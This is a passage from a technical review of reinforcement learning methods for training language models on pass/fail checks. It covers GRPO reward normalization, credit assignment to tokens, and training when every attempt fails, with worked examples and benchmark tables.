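Adding rewards together before normalizing can also hide useful differences between attempts. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two attempts and two pass/fail rewards. If one attempt earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO instead normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results, so earning both counts twice as much as earning one. On a tool-calling task, it scored higher than GRPO on both correctness and format. GRPO without the standard deviation matched the gain in correctness, but the model did not learn the format.

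A small bonus has a large effect when every attempt fails the main check. Suppose all eight duration functions fail, but two of them earn a bonus of 0.01 for tidy formatting. The average is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.00433, so the tidy failures get a normalized reward of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if the two had passed. Making the bonus smaller doesn't help, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion.

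Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed this effect in agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agents earned a reward of 10 for success and a small extra reward for predicting what they would see next. They ended up predicting almost perfectly, but their final success rate never exceeded 1%, whether the coefficient on the extra reward was 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of agents trained without the extra reward.

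Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model, and the scale of the reward then matters too. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and a coefficient β sets its strength. In plain REINFORCE, switching rewards from 1/0 to +1/−1 doubles the verdicts' effect on the weight update, on average, but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty becomes half as strong relative to the reward.

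With GRPO, the choice between 1/0 and +1/−1 again makes no difference, provided the penalty stays outside the reward. However, GRPO's division strengthens the verdicts' effect on the weights by an amount that depends on the task, while leaving the penalty unchanged. Some programs instead subtract the penalty from the reward before normalizing. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this changes what training maximizes, because the division then rescales the penalty too. The paper recommends computing advantages from the verdicts alone and adding the penalty afterward.

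### What each method maximizes

For a single task, all of these methods are designed to raise p. They differ in how much an improvement on one task counts relative to an improvement on another. Davis and Recht showed that several common methods maximize some increasing function of p, averaged over all tasks.

REINFORCE maximizes p itself. A second method keeps only the passing attempts and averages ∇log π(y) over them. Its expected result is close to the gradient of log p, because

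∇log p = ∇p / p = average of ∇log π(y) over passing attempts

The match is exact if the program samples until it has a fixed number of passes, and approximate if it samples a fixed number of attempts and skips the task when none pass. GRPO approximately maximizes 2 arcsin √p, whose gradient is ∇p / √(p(1 − p)). The arcsine arises because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the pass/fail reward, which is √(p(1 − p)).

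The number multiplying ∇p is the weight a method gives a task. The table shows the weights for very large groups, followed by the weights for groups of eight calculated from Davis and Recht's formulas.

| Method | Maximizes | Weight | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.01, groups of eight | At p = 0.5, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over passes | log p | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
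| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | about 10 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

In large groups, averaging over passes gives a task with a 1% success probability 50 times the weight of a task with a 50% success probability, while GRPO gives it five times the weight. With eight attempts per group, the differences are much smaller because most groups for the 1% task contain no passes to weight.

GRPO's weight also rises on tasks that the generator almost always passes. At p = 0.99, it is about 10, while the weight for log p is close to 1. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) treats this as a flaw and proposes a method that avoids it.

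A task with a large weight can still get a small update, because ∇p tends to be small on hard tasks. In the two-function example, the slope of p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 on the hard task (p = 0.01) and 0.25 on the medium one (p = 0.5). Multiplied by the large-group weights, these slopes give the hard task an expected update about 1/25 the size of the medium task's under REINFORCE, about 1/5 the size under GRPO, and about twice the size under log p. This is why *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting* can describe GRPO as giving less emphasis to hard and easy tasks, even though GRPO's weight is highest on them.

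Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself, because a sufficiently capable generator would reach p = 1 on every task under all of them. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the best option varies by task. Their argument is about where training would end up with unlimited capacity. Real training stops much earlier, and until then the weights affect which tasks improve first. The selection of tasks also affects this, and *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that every rule for choosing tasks amounts to a different objective.

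*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for log p. Its method, MaxRL, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by that average instead of by the standard deviation. With two passes in eight, a pass gets +3 and a fail gets −1. With one pass in eight, the pass gets +7 and a fail still gets −1. On two Qwen3 models trained on about 50,000 math problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. With a perfect check to pick out correct answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to match GRPO. When a much smaller model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of problems, MaxRL improved more slowly at first and overtook GRPO after about 30 epochs.

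Zhu and colleagues found that training on passes reduced variety, unlike in these results, but their method weighted passes differently. It gave every passing attempt the same weight, so easy problems, which produce the most passes, had the most influence. This corresponds to maximizing p. Averaging over the passes for each problem gives a lone pass as much influence as eight passes combined on an easier problem, and MaxRL also makes failing attempts less likely. Knowing that a method trains only on passes is therefore not enough to predict its effect.

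MaxRL's advantage may not carry over to every setting. *ANCORA* (2026) also divides by the average, but its early runs showed no large or consistent difference from dividing by the standard deviation. Those runs were not a controlled comparison.

Evidence is also mixed on whether GRPO should divide by the standard deviation. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the division lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 0.85 to 0.60 but raised a 3-billion-parameter model's from 0.84 to 0.86. *Part I* (2025) got better results with a standard deviation computed over the whole batch of tasks. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that the division did harm with a noisy learned reward but made little difference with sparse, noise-free ones. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*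 (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such variation, which is that dividing separately for each task should help when the training tasks differ a lot and help little when they are similar. So far the evidence fits Davis and Recht's view that the best choice depends on the setting, although MaxRL's results make log p a serious candidate for math.

### Fine-tuning on successful retries

Thompson proposes another way to train on passes, using the record of a retry loop. In this proposal, a second language model called the Coach reads a failed artifact and the guard's result and writes advice for the next try. When a retry passes, the generator is fine-tuned to reproduce the passing artifact. The loss is

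L = −average of log π(passing artifact | original context, Coach's feedback)

If each episode ends at its first pass, every solved task contributes one example, however many failures came before. This resembles sampling until a pass appears, which maximizes log p. Tasks that exhaust their retries contribute nothing.

The important difference is the feedback in the context. Suppose the first duration function crashes on an empty string, the Coach points this out, and the second version passes. Training on this record makes the generator more likely to handle empty strings when the prompt mentions them, but in later use the first attempt has no such message. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of a pass given feedback, while Thompson wants fewer retries, which depends on the probability of a pass without feedback.

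Training may still improve first attempts if what the generator learns from corrections also helps when it has no feedback. Thompson hopes it will absorb the reasoning behind the correction. Like Thompson's +1/−1 reward, the proposal is untested. A developer could also remove the feedback and train the generator to produce the corrected function from the original prompt. This would be closer to how the generator is later used, but the examples would no longer be typical of its output for that prompt, so the derivation for log p would not apply exactly.

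### Why GRPO improves on the starting model

Mroueh proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, GRPO always leads to a higher success probability than the starting model's. Mroueh included a drift penalty with coefficient β, left out clipping, and assumed that each round of training finds the best of all conceivable generators for that round's advantages.

In that case, each round multiplies the starting model's odds of passing by a factor that depends on the previous round's success probability, p:

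new odds = starting odds × exp(1 / (β √(p(1 − p) + ε)))

The odds are the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a fail, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The expression inside the exponential is positive, so the factor is greater than 1 and the new success probability is always higher than the starting one. The probability rises because a pass always gets a higher advantage than a fail, while the drift penalty applies equally to both.

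With a starting success probability of 0.25 and a very strong penalty (β = 5), the first round raises the probability to about 0.35, and it settles near 0.34 in later rounds. With β = 1, it settles near 0.81. The probability does not always rise from one round to the next, and for some settings it never settles, but it stays above its starting value.

Mroueh also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on grade-school math problems with β = 0.1, and average success on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The formula correctly predicts an increase, but it would put success near 100% on almost any question the starting model could sometimes answer, which greatly overstates what a run of limited length achieves on new questions. The formula also predicts no improvement when the starting probability is zero, because multiplying odds of zero by any factor gives zero. This matches the experiment, where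 success hardly improved on questions that the starting model never answered correctly.

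## Which part of an output gets the credit

GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, even if a single token made the program fail. *Credit assignment* means working out which tokens or steps caused a reward.

### One verdict for every token

A language model writes an attempt one token at a time. The probability of the whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the task x and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

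log π(y) = Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t. Training multiplies the gradient of this sum by the attempt's advantage, A:

A ∇log π(y) = Σ A ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The same A appears in every term, so a single verdict scales the update for every token equally.

*Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) gives an example of a bug that makes this a problem. A function should return the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence in a list. For [1, 3, 3, 5] the answer is 3 (1, 3, 5). The generated function compares numbers with >= instead of >, so it counts both 3s and returns 4.

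Suppose a program with this bug is 400 tokens long and is one of six failures in a group of eight. Its advantage is −0.58, and training applies that number to all 400 tokens. The update therefore makes the 399 correct tokens less likely, along with the one that caused the bug.

Much of this unfair blame cancels out across attempts. If all eight programs start with the same line, that line gets +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, which adds up to zero. But `>` appears only in the passing programs and `>=` only in the failing ones, so training moves probability from `>=` to `>`.

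Harmless choices cancel less reliably. Suppose each program names a variable either "n" or "size", with equal probability. In nearly half of such groups, both passing programs use the same name while at least one failing program uses the other. Training then reinforces the name along with the operator.

Averaging advantage times slope over the group, as in the earlier two-function example, gives the operator a push of 0.43 in the right direction. The push on the variable name averages zero over many groups, but in a single group of eight attempts it is typically about 0.18 in one direction or the other. With 50 independent choices like the variable name, the random pushes have a combined size of about 1.25, nearly three times the push on the operator. With 800 attempts instead of eight, their combined size would be about 0.125.

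Giving every token in an output the same advantage is right on average, because a token's expected update depends only on how much that token changes the chance of passing. But the updates take more attempts to approach that average as outputs get longer and contain more choices.

### The information in a verdict

Information theory puts a limit on how much any training method can learn from a verdict. If an attempt passes with probability p, its verdict carries on average

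−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass/fail verdict carries an average of one bit of information when the probability of passing, p, is 0.5, about 0.81 bits at p = 0.25 and about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, a pass carries 6.6 bits, but 99% of the verdicts are failures, which carry about 0.014 bits each.

Identifying one wrong token among 400 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 400, or about 8.6, bits of information. Getting that much information requires at least nine pass/fail verdicts at p = 0.5 and more than 100 at p = 0.01, even if every attempt is designed to narrow down the candidates. Randomly sampled attempts are much less efficient.

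The limit applies only to the verdict. Running a program can also produce an error message, a list of failed tests and a record of every variable's value. Most methods for assigning credit to parts of an output use this extra information or obtain more verdicts.

### Critics, error lines and masks

The early methods date from 2022 to 2024. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, used four reward levels:

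| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1.0 |
| Crashes when run | −0.6 |
| Runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| Passes every test | +1.0 |

They also trained a second, smaller network, called a *critic*, to predict which of the four results a program would get. At each token, the critic estimates the probability of the result that occurred, and that probability becomes the token's weight in the update. If a program failed a test, the largest penalties go to the tokens where the critic gave a failed test the highest probability.

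Le and colleagues tested this on APPS, a benchmark with 5,000 test problems from coding websites, using a model with 770 million parameters. The model solved 2.00% of the problems before reinforcement learning. Training with equal weights for all tokens lowered that share to 1.62%, while training with the critic raised it to 2.20%. A rule that reduced the weight steadily from the first token to the last gave 1.64%, so the critic's weights were more useful than weights based only on position.

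However, a critic's weight measures how predictable the result is at that point, not which token caused it. Once the program contains the wrong operator, it will fail whatever comes next, so an accurate critic would also give high weights to the harmless tokens after the bug.

In *RLTF*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used the line number in Python's error messages to decide which tokens to penalize. For a division by zero or an undefined name, they added a penalty to the tokens of the line that crashed, scaled up so that a short line counted as much as a whole program. For a timeout or runaway recursion, where no single line is clearly at fault, they applied the penalty to the entire program. They added no such penalty for bad indentation.

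Adding this penalty raised success on APPS from 1.37% to 1.41%, or about two more problems in 5,000. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the share solved at least once rose from 18.31% to 19.32%. In a test of the full method on a larger model, fewer programs crashed, but more ran and gave wrong answers. Liu and colleagues concluded that errors of meaning were harder to fix than crashes. One reason is that a mistake like the wrong comparison operator raises no error, so it has no line number. Even when a program crashes, the mistake may be on an earlier line, such as one that set a divisor to zero.

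*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) excludes code from the update if the tests never ran it. In one example, only 75% of a program ran on a test input. The other 25% could not have affected that test's result, so there was no reason to reward or penalize it.

Dou and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is older than GRPO and uses a critic. On a cleaned-up version of APPS, plain PPO solved 31.7% of problems and PPO with masking solved 34.6%. They also tried a curriculum in which the model first completed partly written solutions. The model solved 35.5% with the curriculum alone and 36.1% with masking added, so masking helped much less when the curriculum was in place.

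Masking doesn't help with the comparison operator, because both the operator and nearly all of the correct code around it run during the test.

### Resampling from the middle of an attempt

Another approach is to stop partway through an attempt and sample several new endings from the same point. The fraction of endings that pass is an estimate of the chance of success from that point. The credit for a token or passage is the change in this estimate from just before it to just after it.

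In the subsequence example, suppose one in four continuations starting just before the operator would pass. After `>=`, none pass, so the operator's credit is −0.25. After `>`, they all pass, so its credit is +0.75. A harmless variable name would leave the chance of passing unchanged and get no credit or blame.

*VinePPO* (2024) replaced PPO's critic with estimates made by sampling several endings from a partial output. Reinforcement learning rarely allows this, because most environments cannot return to an intermediate state, but a language model can continue from any piece of text. The drawback is the amount of text generated, since sampling eight endings after every token of one 400-token program would take about 640,000 tokens.

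Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, limited computation by cutting each attempt only once. They discarded the last 10% of the reasoning and sampled eight new endings. In a preliminary study on math problems, new endings for short correct attempts at the hardest problems reached a correct answer only 74% of the time. Many incorrect attempts also contained reasoning that could lead to the right answer. For both correct and incorrect attempts, the new endings disagreed with the original result more often when the attempt was shorter.

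Their explanation is that models sometimes guess before their reasoning has settled the answer. The reward then reinforces the whole attempt if the guess is lucky and penalizes sound reasoning if it isn't. They call the reasoning behind the lucky guesses low quality. That may be too harsh, since 74% could be a good success rate on a hard problem, but a reward of 1 does overstate how reliable the reasoning was.

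In training, Qian and colleagues replaced each attempt's reward with the average reward of its eight endings. If an attempt scored above its group's average but had a wrong answer, they replaced it with one of its correct continuations. All tokens of an attempt still shared one advantage, so the method scores the reasoning as a whole more fairly but doesn't locate mistakes inside it.

Two models with about 30 billion parameters were trained separately on math and on code. The table compares the results on AIME 2026 and on two versions of LiveCodeBench (LCB).

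| Model | Training | AIME 2026 | LCB v5 | LCB v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | None | 89.6% | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| Nemotron | GRPO, 16 attempts | 91.5% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Nemotron | GRPO, 128 attempts | 91.9% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| Nemotron | New endings | 95.4% | 74.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 | None | 87.1% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3 | GRPO, 16 attempts | 89.0% | 74.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3 | GRPO, 128 attempts | 87.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
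| Qwen3 | New endings | 90.0% | 76.8% | 72.1% |

Generating the new endings roughly doubled the computation spent on attempts, while using 128 attempts per problem made each training step take eight times as much computation. The extra verdicts were therefore more useful near the end of existing attempts than on complete new ones, at least in math. Coding scores improved on version 5 but not consistently on version 6. The largest AIME 2026 gain over GRPO, 3.9 points, is only about one problem out of 30, and the reported scores come from whichever checkpoint did best on the test problems.

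The results depend on where the reasoning is cut. Keeping a quarter or less of the reasoning made the Nemotron model worse than before training, because the endings' success then mostly reflected how hard the problem was. Keeping 99% lowered AIME 2026 accuracy to 90.6%, since the answer was often already in the text. Two endings per attempt were enough to reach 94.6%.

### Comparing execution traces

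Watching a program run is a more direct way to find a mistake in code. Kumar and colleagues run a failed program and a reference solution on the first test that the program fails. They record the state of both programs at an average of about 12 points per program and look for the earliest difference.

For the input [1, 3, 3, 5], the reference solution and the faulty program agree on the first two comparisons, which are both between 3 and 1. They differ on the third, which compares 3 with 3. The reference solution rejects it because the numbers are equal, while the faulty program accepts it. A second language model, the debugger, matches this difference to a short passage of code, and training applies the attempt's entire advantage to that passage.

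Spreading an advantage of −0.58 evenly over 400 tokens gives each token about −0.0014. Assigning it only to a five-token passage that contains the operator gives each of those tokens about −0.12 and the other 395 tokens zero.

About 35% of attempts in training received this treatment. Another 8% did not compile or crashed, and the error message gave the location of the error. The rest were either correct or too different from the reference solution, and their tokens shared the advantage equally.

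The experiments trained DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and tested it on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The scores are for a single attempt.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 65.4% |
| GRPO | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| Random passage | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| Last difference | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| First difference, 7B debugger | 82.1% | 68.9% |
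| First difference, 1.5B debugger | 78.9% | 66.1% |
| First difference, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as debugger | 83.7% | 67.8% |

Finding the first difference worked better than choosing a passage at random, and the whole method added 18% to training time. But the gain over GRPO on HumanEval is only about five problems. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because the trace method's prompts included hints about the reference solution's structure and GRPO's did not.

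Kumar and colleagues write that even the 1.5-billion-parameter debugger gave meaningful gains, but training with it produced slightly lower scores than GRPO on both benchmarks. They argue that the trained model did not simply copy the debugger's knowledge, because it scored 8.2 points higher on HumanEval than the debugger did when writing code. This is weak evidence, since the model was already 7.9 points ahead before training. Better evidence is that fine-tuning on code written by the teacher model lowered the HumanEval score to 60.9%.

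The method needs a reference solution for every training task. It can also penalize original solutions, because a program that passes every test still gets no reward if it breaks the structural rules taken from the reference.

### Training on the error message

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found a way to train on the check's feedback, which a retry loop only adds to the prompt. Their method, SDPO, works as follows:

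1. The generator writes an attempt, and the check returns feedback, such as "expected 3, got 4".
2. The training program adds the feedback to the prompt and has the same model recalculate the probability of each token in the original attempt. The model doesn't write anything new.
3. Each token's advantage is the logarithm of its probability with the feedback divided by its probability without it.

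Suppose the generator originally gave `>=` a probability of 0.75 and `>` a probability of 0.25. With the feedback in the prompt, these change to 0.15 and 0.85. The advantage is log(0.15/0.75), or about −1.6, for `>=` and log(0.85/0.25), or about +1.2, for `>`. If the feedback doesn't change the probability of a variable name, its advantage is zero.

Training then moves the probabilities the generator assigns without feedback toward those it assigns with feedback. This avoids the mismatch in Thompson's proposal to fine-tune on successful retries, which trains the generator only with feedback present.

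SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 131 LiveCodeBench problems from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts. Training used a random half of each problem's tests, and the final score used all of them. Because the model was trained and scored on the same problems, the results don't show how well either method works on new ones.

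To find out where the gain came from, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's token advantages into a single number for each attempt. This version did worse than full SDPO but better than GRPO, so the improvement came partly from having more information and partly from applying it to the right tokens.

The feedback in these experiments often included a passing program as well as the check's output, because SDPO added one to the prompt if another attempt in the group had passed. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only the check's output, 42.6% with only a passing program, and 48.3% with both.

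SDPO also depends on the model's ability to recognize its own mistakes. It helped larger models more than small ones, and it did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. If a model misreads an error message, SDPO can penalize correct code, and more attempts won't necessarily fix that because the model may repeat the mistake. When all tokens in an attempt instead share one advantage based on the pass/fail verdict, the credit is noisy, but the errors average out over many attempts.

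### Treating the whole output as one action

*SPPO*, by contrast, argues that training on long reasoning tasks works better without assigning credit to individual tokens. It treats the whole response as a single action with a single advantage, and argues that GRPO succeeds because it implicitly does the same.

PPO's critic is supposed to estimate the chance of success after every token, but in the examples the paper plots, its estimates distinguished correct attempts from incorrect ones only near the end. As a result, a token's advantage depended more on its position than on its contribution, which the paper calls the "tail effect".

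*SPPO* replaces this critic with one that takes only the task as input and predicts the chance that the generator will solve it. Every token gets the same advantage, which is the reward minus this prediction. Because the prediction serves as the baseline, training needs only one attempt per task instead of a group.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of math problems.

| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
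|---|---|---|
| None | 44.96% | 52.49% |
| PPO | 44.06% | 56.44% |
| GRPO | 47.08% | 57.44% |
| *SPPO* | 48.06% | 58.11% |

*SPPO* also matched GRPO's best performance while training 5.9 times as fast. Ordinary token-level PPO still became unstable when trained with SPPO's critic loss, which suggests that SPPO's stability came from the shared advantage.

These results are good evidence that an inaccurate estimate for each token can be worse than no estimate. They don't show whether accurate estimates would help, because the comparison did not include resampling or execution traces. *VinePPO* addresses the same weakness in PPO's critic by replacing the critic with better estimates. *SPPO* also tested only math tasks, which have no running program to compare with a reference. A single shared advantage seems a sensible default for long reasoning, but code gives developers more ways to improve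 on it.

### Checking after every step

Thompson gives an example in which a generator invents a variable at step 2 but the compilation error appears only at step 50, which makes the cause hard to trace. Thompson proposes changing the workflow so that a guard checks every artifact as soon as the generator finishes it. The delay before the reward then falls to one step, and blame for a failure is "instantly and correctly assigned to the most recent generative attempt".

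A guard that checks the output of each step can identify the faulty artifact if the mistake is in the latest one and each step produces a whole artifact. In a ten-step workflow, training can then penalize the fourth artifact for a failure at step 4 and spare the other nine. But the generator may have chosen 400 tokens within that artifact, and the guard returns one verdict for all of them. *SPPO* also reduces the delay between action and reward to one step by counting the whole response as one action, and it doesn't assign credit to individual tokens either.

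Thompson compares guards to the walls of a maze, where an agent learns the way to the exit from the negative reward it gets whenever it hits a wall. But the agent gets feedback on every move, while a generator makes hundreds of choices before a guard returns a result. An artifact can also pass its own check and still make later success impossible, just as the agent can walk a long way into a dead end without hitting a wall.

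That happened in one of Thompson's experiments. The generator first wrote tests from a description of the task, and a guard checked only that the tests were valid Python. The generator then wrote a program, which had to pass those tests. Thompson ran three Qwen2.5-Coder models on six tasks, with 50 trials per task and up to three retries.

| Model | Queue | Template engine | Password validator | All six tasks |
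|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 98% | 68% | 14% | 70% |
| 7B | 98% | 20% | 0% | 57% |
| 3B | 74% | 2% | 0% | 36% |

The password validator had to return exact error messages. Thompson examined the failures and found that the generated tests often expected the wrong output, such as messages in the wrong order for a password that broke several rules. A correct program would fail such a test, and retrying could produce a pass only by making the program wrong. Success in this experiment only meant passing the generated tests, so even the 70% doesn't measure how often the code was correct.

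Thompson did not train on these verdicts. With a reward of +1 or −1 at each step, training would reward the faulty tests for parsing and penalize a correct program for failing them. Thompson recommends that a person review the tests before the generator writes the program, which would catch the error at the step where it occurs. A stronger automatic check on the tests could do the same.

### Credit for each turn

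Some training methods let rewards from later turns count toward earlier ones. *MURPHY* (2025) extends GRPO to retry loops. In one of its schemes, a failed program gets the highest reward earned by itself or any of its later corrections. This credits a program that was a good starting point, but it may also weaken the incentive to get the program right the first time.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReVeal*, trained a generator that alternates between writing code and writing tests for it, much like Thompson's workflow in reverse order. A Python interpreter runs the tests, and the results go into the prompt for the next turn. The rewards for each turn are:

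- The first program earns the share of the task's existing tests that it passes. Later programs earn the improvement over the previous version.
- A set of generated tests earns the share of its tests that a known correct solution passes. It also earns the reward of the program that follows it.

Suppose the first program passes 40% of the existing tests, the revised program passes 90% of them, and 80% of the generated tests are valid. The first program earns 0.4, and the revised one earns 0.5 for the improvement. The generated tests earn 0.8 for being valid and 0.5 for the same improvement, or 1.3 in total.

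A program does not earn the reward for the tests written after it. If it did, the generator could raise its reward by writing trivial code that is easy to test. The tests do share the reward of the next program, because a test of one very easy input is valid but useless, and tests should earn more if they lead to a better program.

The known solution addresses the failure in Thompson's experiment. A test with the wrong expected message would fail on that solution, so it would get no reward, and the training program would not run it on the generator's code. This protection exists only during training, because in later use there is no known solution and the generator has to rely on the tests it writes.

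Jin and colleagues add the turn rewards to an outcome reward for the final program, which applies to every token. The outcome reward is 1 for the correct format plus 5 times the share of tests passed. In the example it is 5.5, much larger than any turn's reward. The baseline is a critic's estimate at each token.

They compared this with training on the outcome reward alone, using a 32-billion-parameter model and up to eight turns at test time. Turn-level credit raised accuracy from 36.1% to 37.7% on LiveCodeBench and from 27.4% to 30.4% on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems. With the outcome reward alone, revisions turned correct solutions into wrong ones in 1.32% of cases on LiveCodeBench and 2.36% on CodeContests. Turn-level credit reduced both rates to zero.

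Most of the improvement over single-turn training came from the extra turns. A model trained to answer in one turn scored 32.8% on LiveCodeBench. Writing and running tests over several turns added 3.3 points with only the outcome reward, and turn-level credit added another 1.6.

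## When every attempt fails, and what training can add

GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same task. On a hard task there may be no differences, because every attempt fails.

### Groups with no signal

If all eight attempts at the duration task fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the gradient. A penalty for drifting from the original model can still change the weights, but it carries no information about the task.

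If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance that all G attempts in a group fail is (1 − p)^G. With p = 0.01 and G = 8, that is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. At that success rate, it takes 69 attempts to have an even chance of at least one pass. The generator also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt passes. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, write the total share of groups that give no learning signal as p^G + (1 − p)^G.

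| Success probability | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 1% or 99% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 10% or 90% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Groups that all pass take as much computation to generate and check as any others. A generator that passes 99% of the time still has a fault to fix, but only about 8% of its groups of eight attempts contain a failure to learn from.

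All-fail groups are common. In *LatentRevise*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 attempts at each of about 14,000 competition-style math problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had no correct attempt on 46.6% of them, and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base had none on 25.8%. The models may still have been able to solve some of these problems, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 32 about 72% of the time.

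### Choosing which tasks to train on

The simplest remedy is to discard groups in which every attempt got the same verdict. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, samples further tasks until it has a full batch of groups with mixed verdicts, which keeps the amount of useful data in each update constant. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, used this "dynamic sampling" to train a reasoning model at Zyphra.

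Discarding a group doesn't recover the compute used to generate it. At p = 0.01, a training program needs on average about 13 groups of eight, or 104 attempts, to find one with both passes and failures. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, DAPO's average single-attempt score was slightly above GRPO's for the smaller model (18.1% against 17.9%) and below it for the larger one (31.0% against 32.8%). DAPO changes other parts of GRPO too, so these scores don't isolate the effect of discarding groups.

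Mahrooghi and colleagues instead chose tasks before generating any attempts. They trained a small language model, the selector, to predict from the question alone the standard deviation of the verdicts, which is largest at p = 0.5. For each group, the training program drew eight random questions. It usually used the one with the highest prediction, but 20% of the time it picked one of the eight at random. The selector kept learning from the generator's latest results, so its choices changed as the generator improved.

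On a set of more than three million math problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 52.6% accuracy with the selector and 48.3% with plain GRPO after the same number of steps. Across five models, the selector reduced the steps needed to match GRPO's final accuracy by 28–64% on this set and by 26–78% on a smaller set of about 50,000 problems. The comparison fairly accounted for the selector's computation, since the selector occupied one of the eight GPUs. On the smaller set, however, a method that recorded past results for each question did better than the selector with Qwen2.5-7B (38.9% against 36.0%).

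A batch can have an average pass rate of 50% and still provide little training signal. If half its tasks are trivial and half are impossible, almost every group has identical verdicts. An earlier selection method kept the average reward closer to 0.5 than the selector did, but produced more groups without signal.

Some tasks have adjustable difficulty. Washbourne and colleagues used 400 puzzle generators and first found the setting at which their model solved each puzzle about half the time. During training, the difficulty went up one level when more than 70% of a group passed, and down one level when none did. The right setting varied widely, since the model could solve some puzzles at levels above 100 and rarely solved others even at level 0.

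### Experiments with zero reward

Selecting tasks of middling difficulty excludes the ones the generator can't do, but a developer may want it to learn exactly those. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this case in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using a puzzle about star-shaped graphs, which have a central node with several branches. Given a list of a graph's connections, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had to write the path from the center to a particular node at the end of one branch. It could reason before answering, and it earned a reward only for the exact path. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never succeeded.

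Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods on these graphs, and all four ended with a success rate of zero. One was Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Its failure was expected because it had no rewards to compare. The other three were meant to handle rare rewards better.

VinePPO is meant to give a dense reward by sampling new endings to score each reasoning step. But every new ending failed too, so the estimated chance of success was 0 both before and after each step. Every step therefore got an advantage of 0, and sampling more endings didn't help.

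Progress Rewards uses a different model, called the prover, to write the new endings. With the original model as the prover, all the endings failed again. Prakash and Buvanesh then used provers that could already solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These gave nonzero advantages to about 50% and 60% of steps, but the generator still solved nothing and often filled its output with repeated characters or words. They attribute this to the provers behaving too differently from the generator, so that a step that helped a prover did not necessarily help the generator. They did not test this directly, but the result shows that a dense reward can also fail to help.

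The last method, best-of-N fine-tuning, rewards the model for getting at least one correct answer in N attempts, which should encourage variety. But when nearly every attempt fails, its formula gives failures very large negative weights. The outputs again degenerated into repetition. A stronger drift penalty kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time. A programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on the hard graphs.

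Adding easier tasks did work. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the hard graphs with an equal number of graphs that had five branches of five nodes, Dr. GRPO learned to solve both. A model trained only on the five-by-five graphs reached about 65% on the hard ones and served as the weaker of the two provers.

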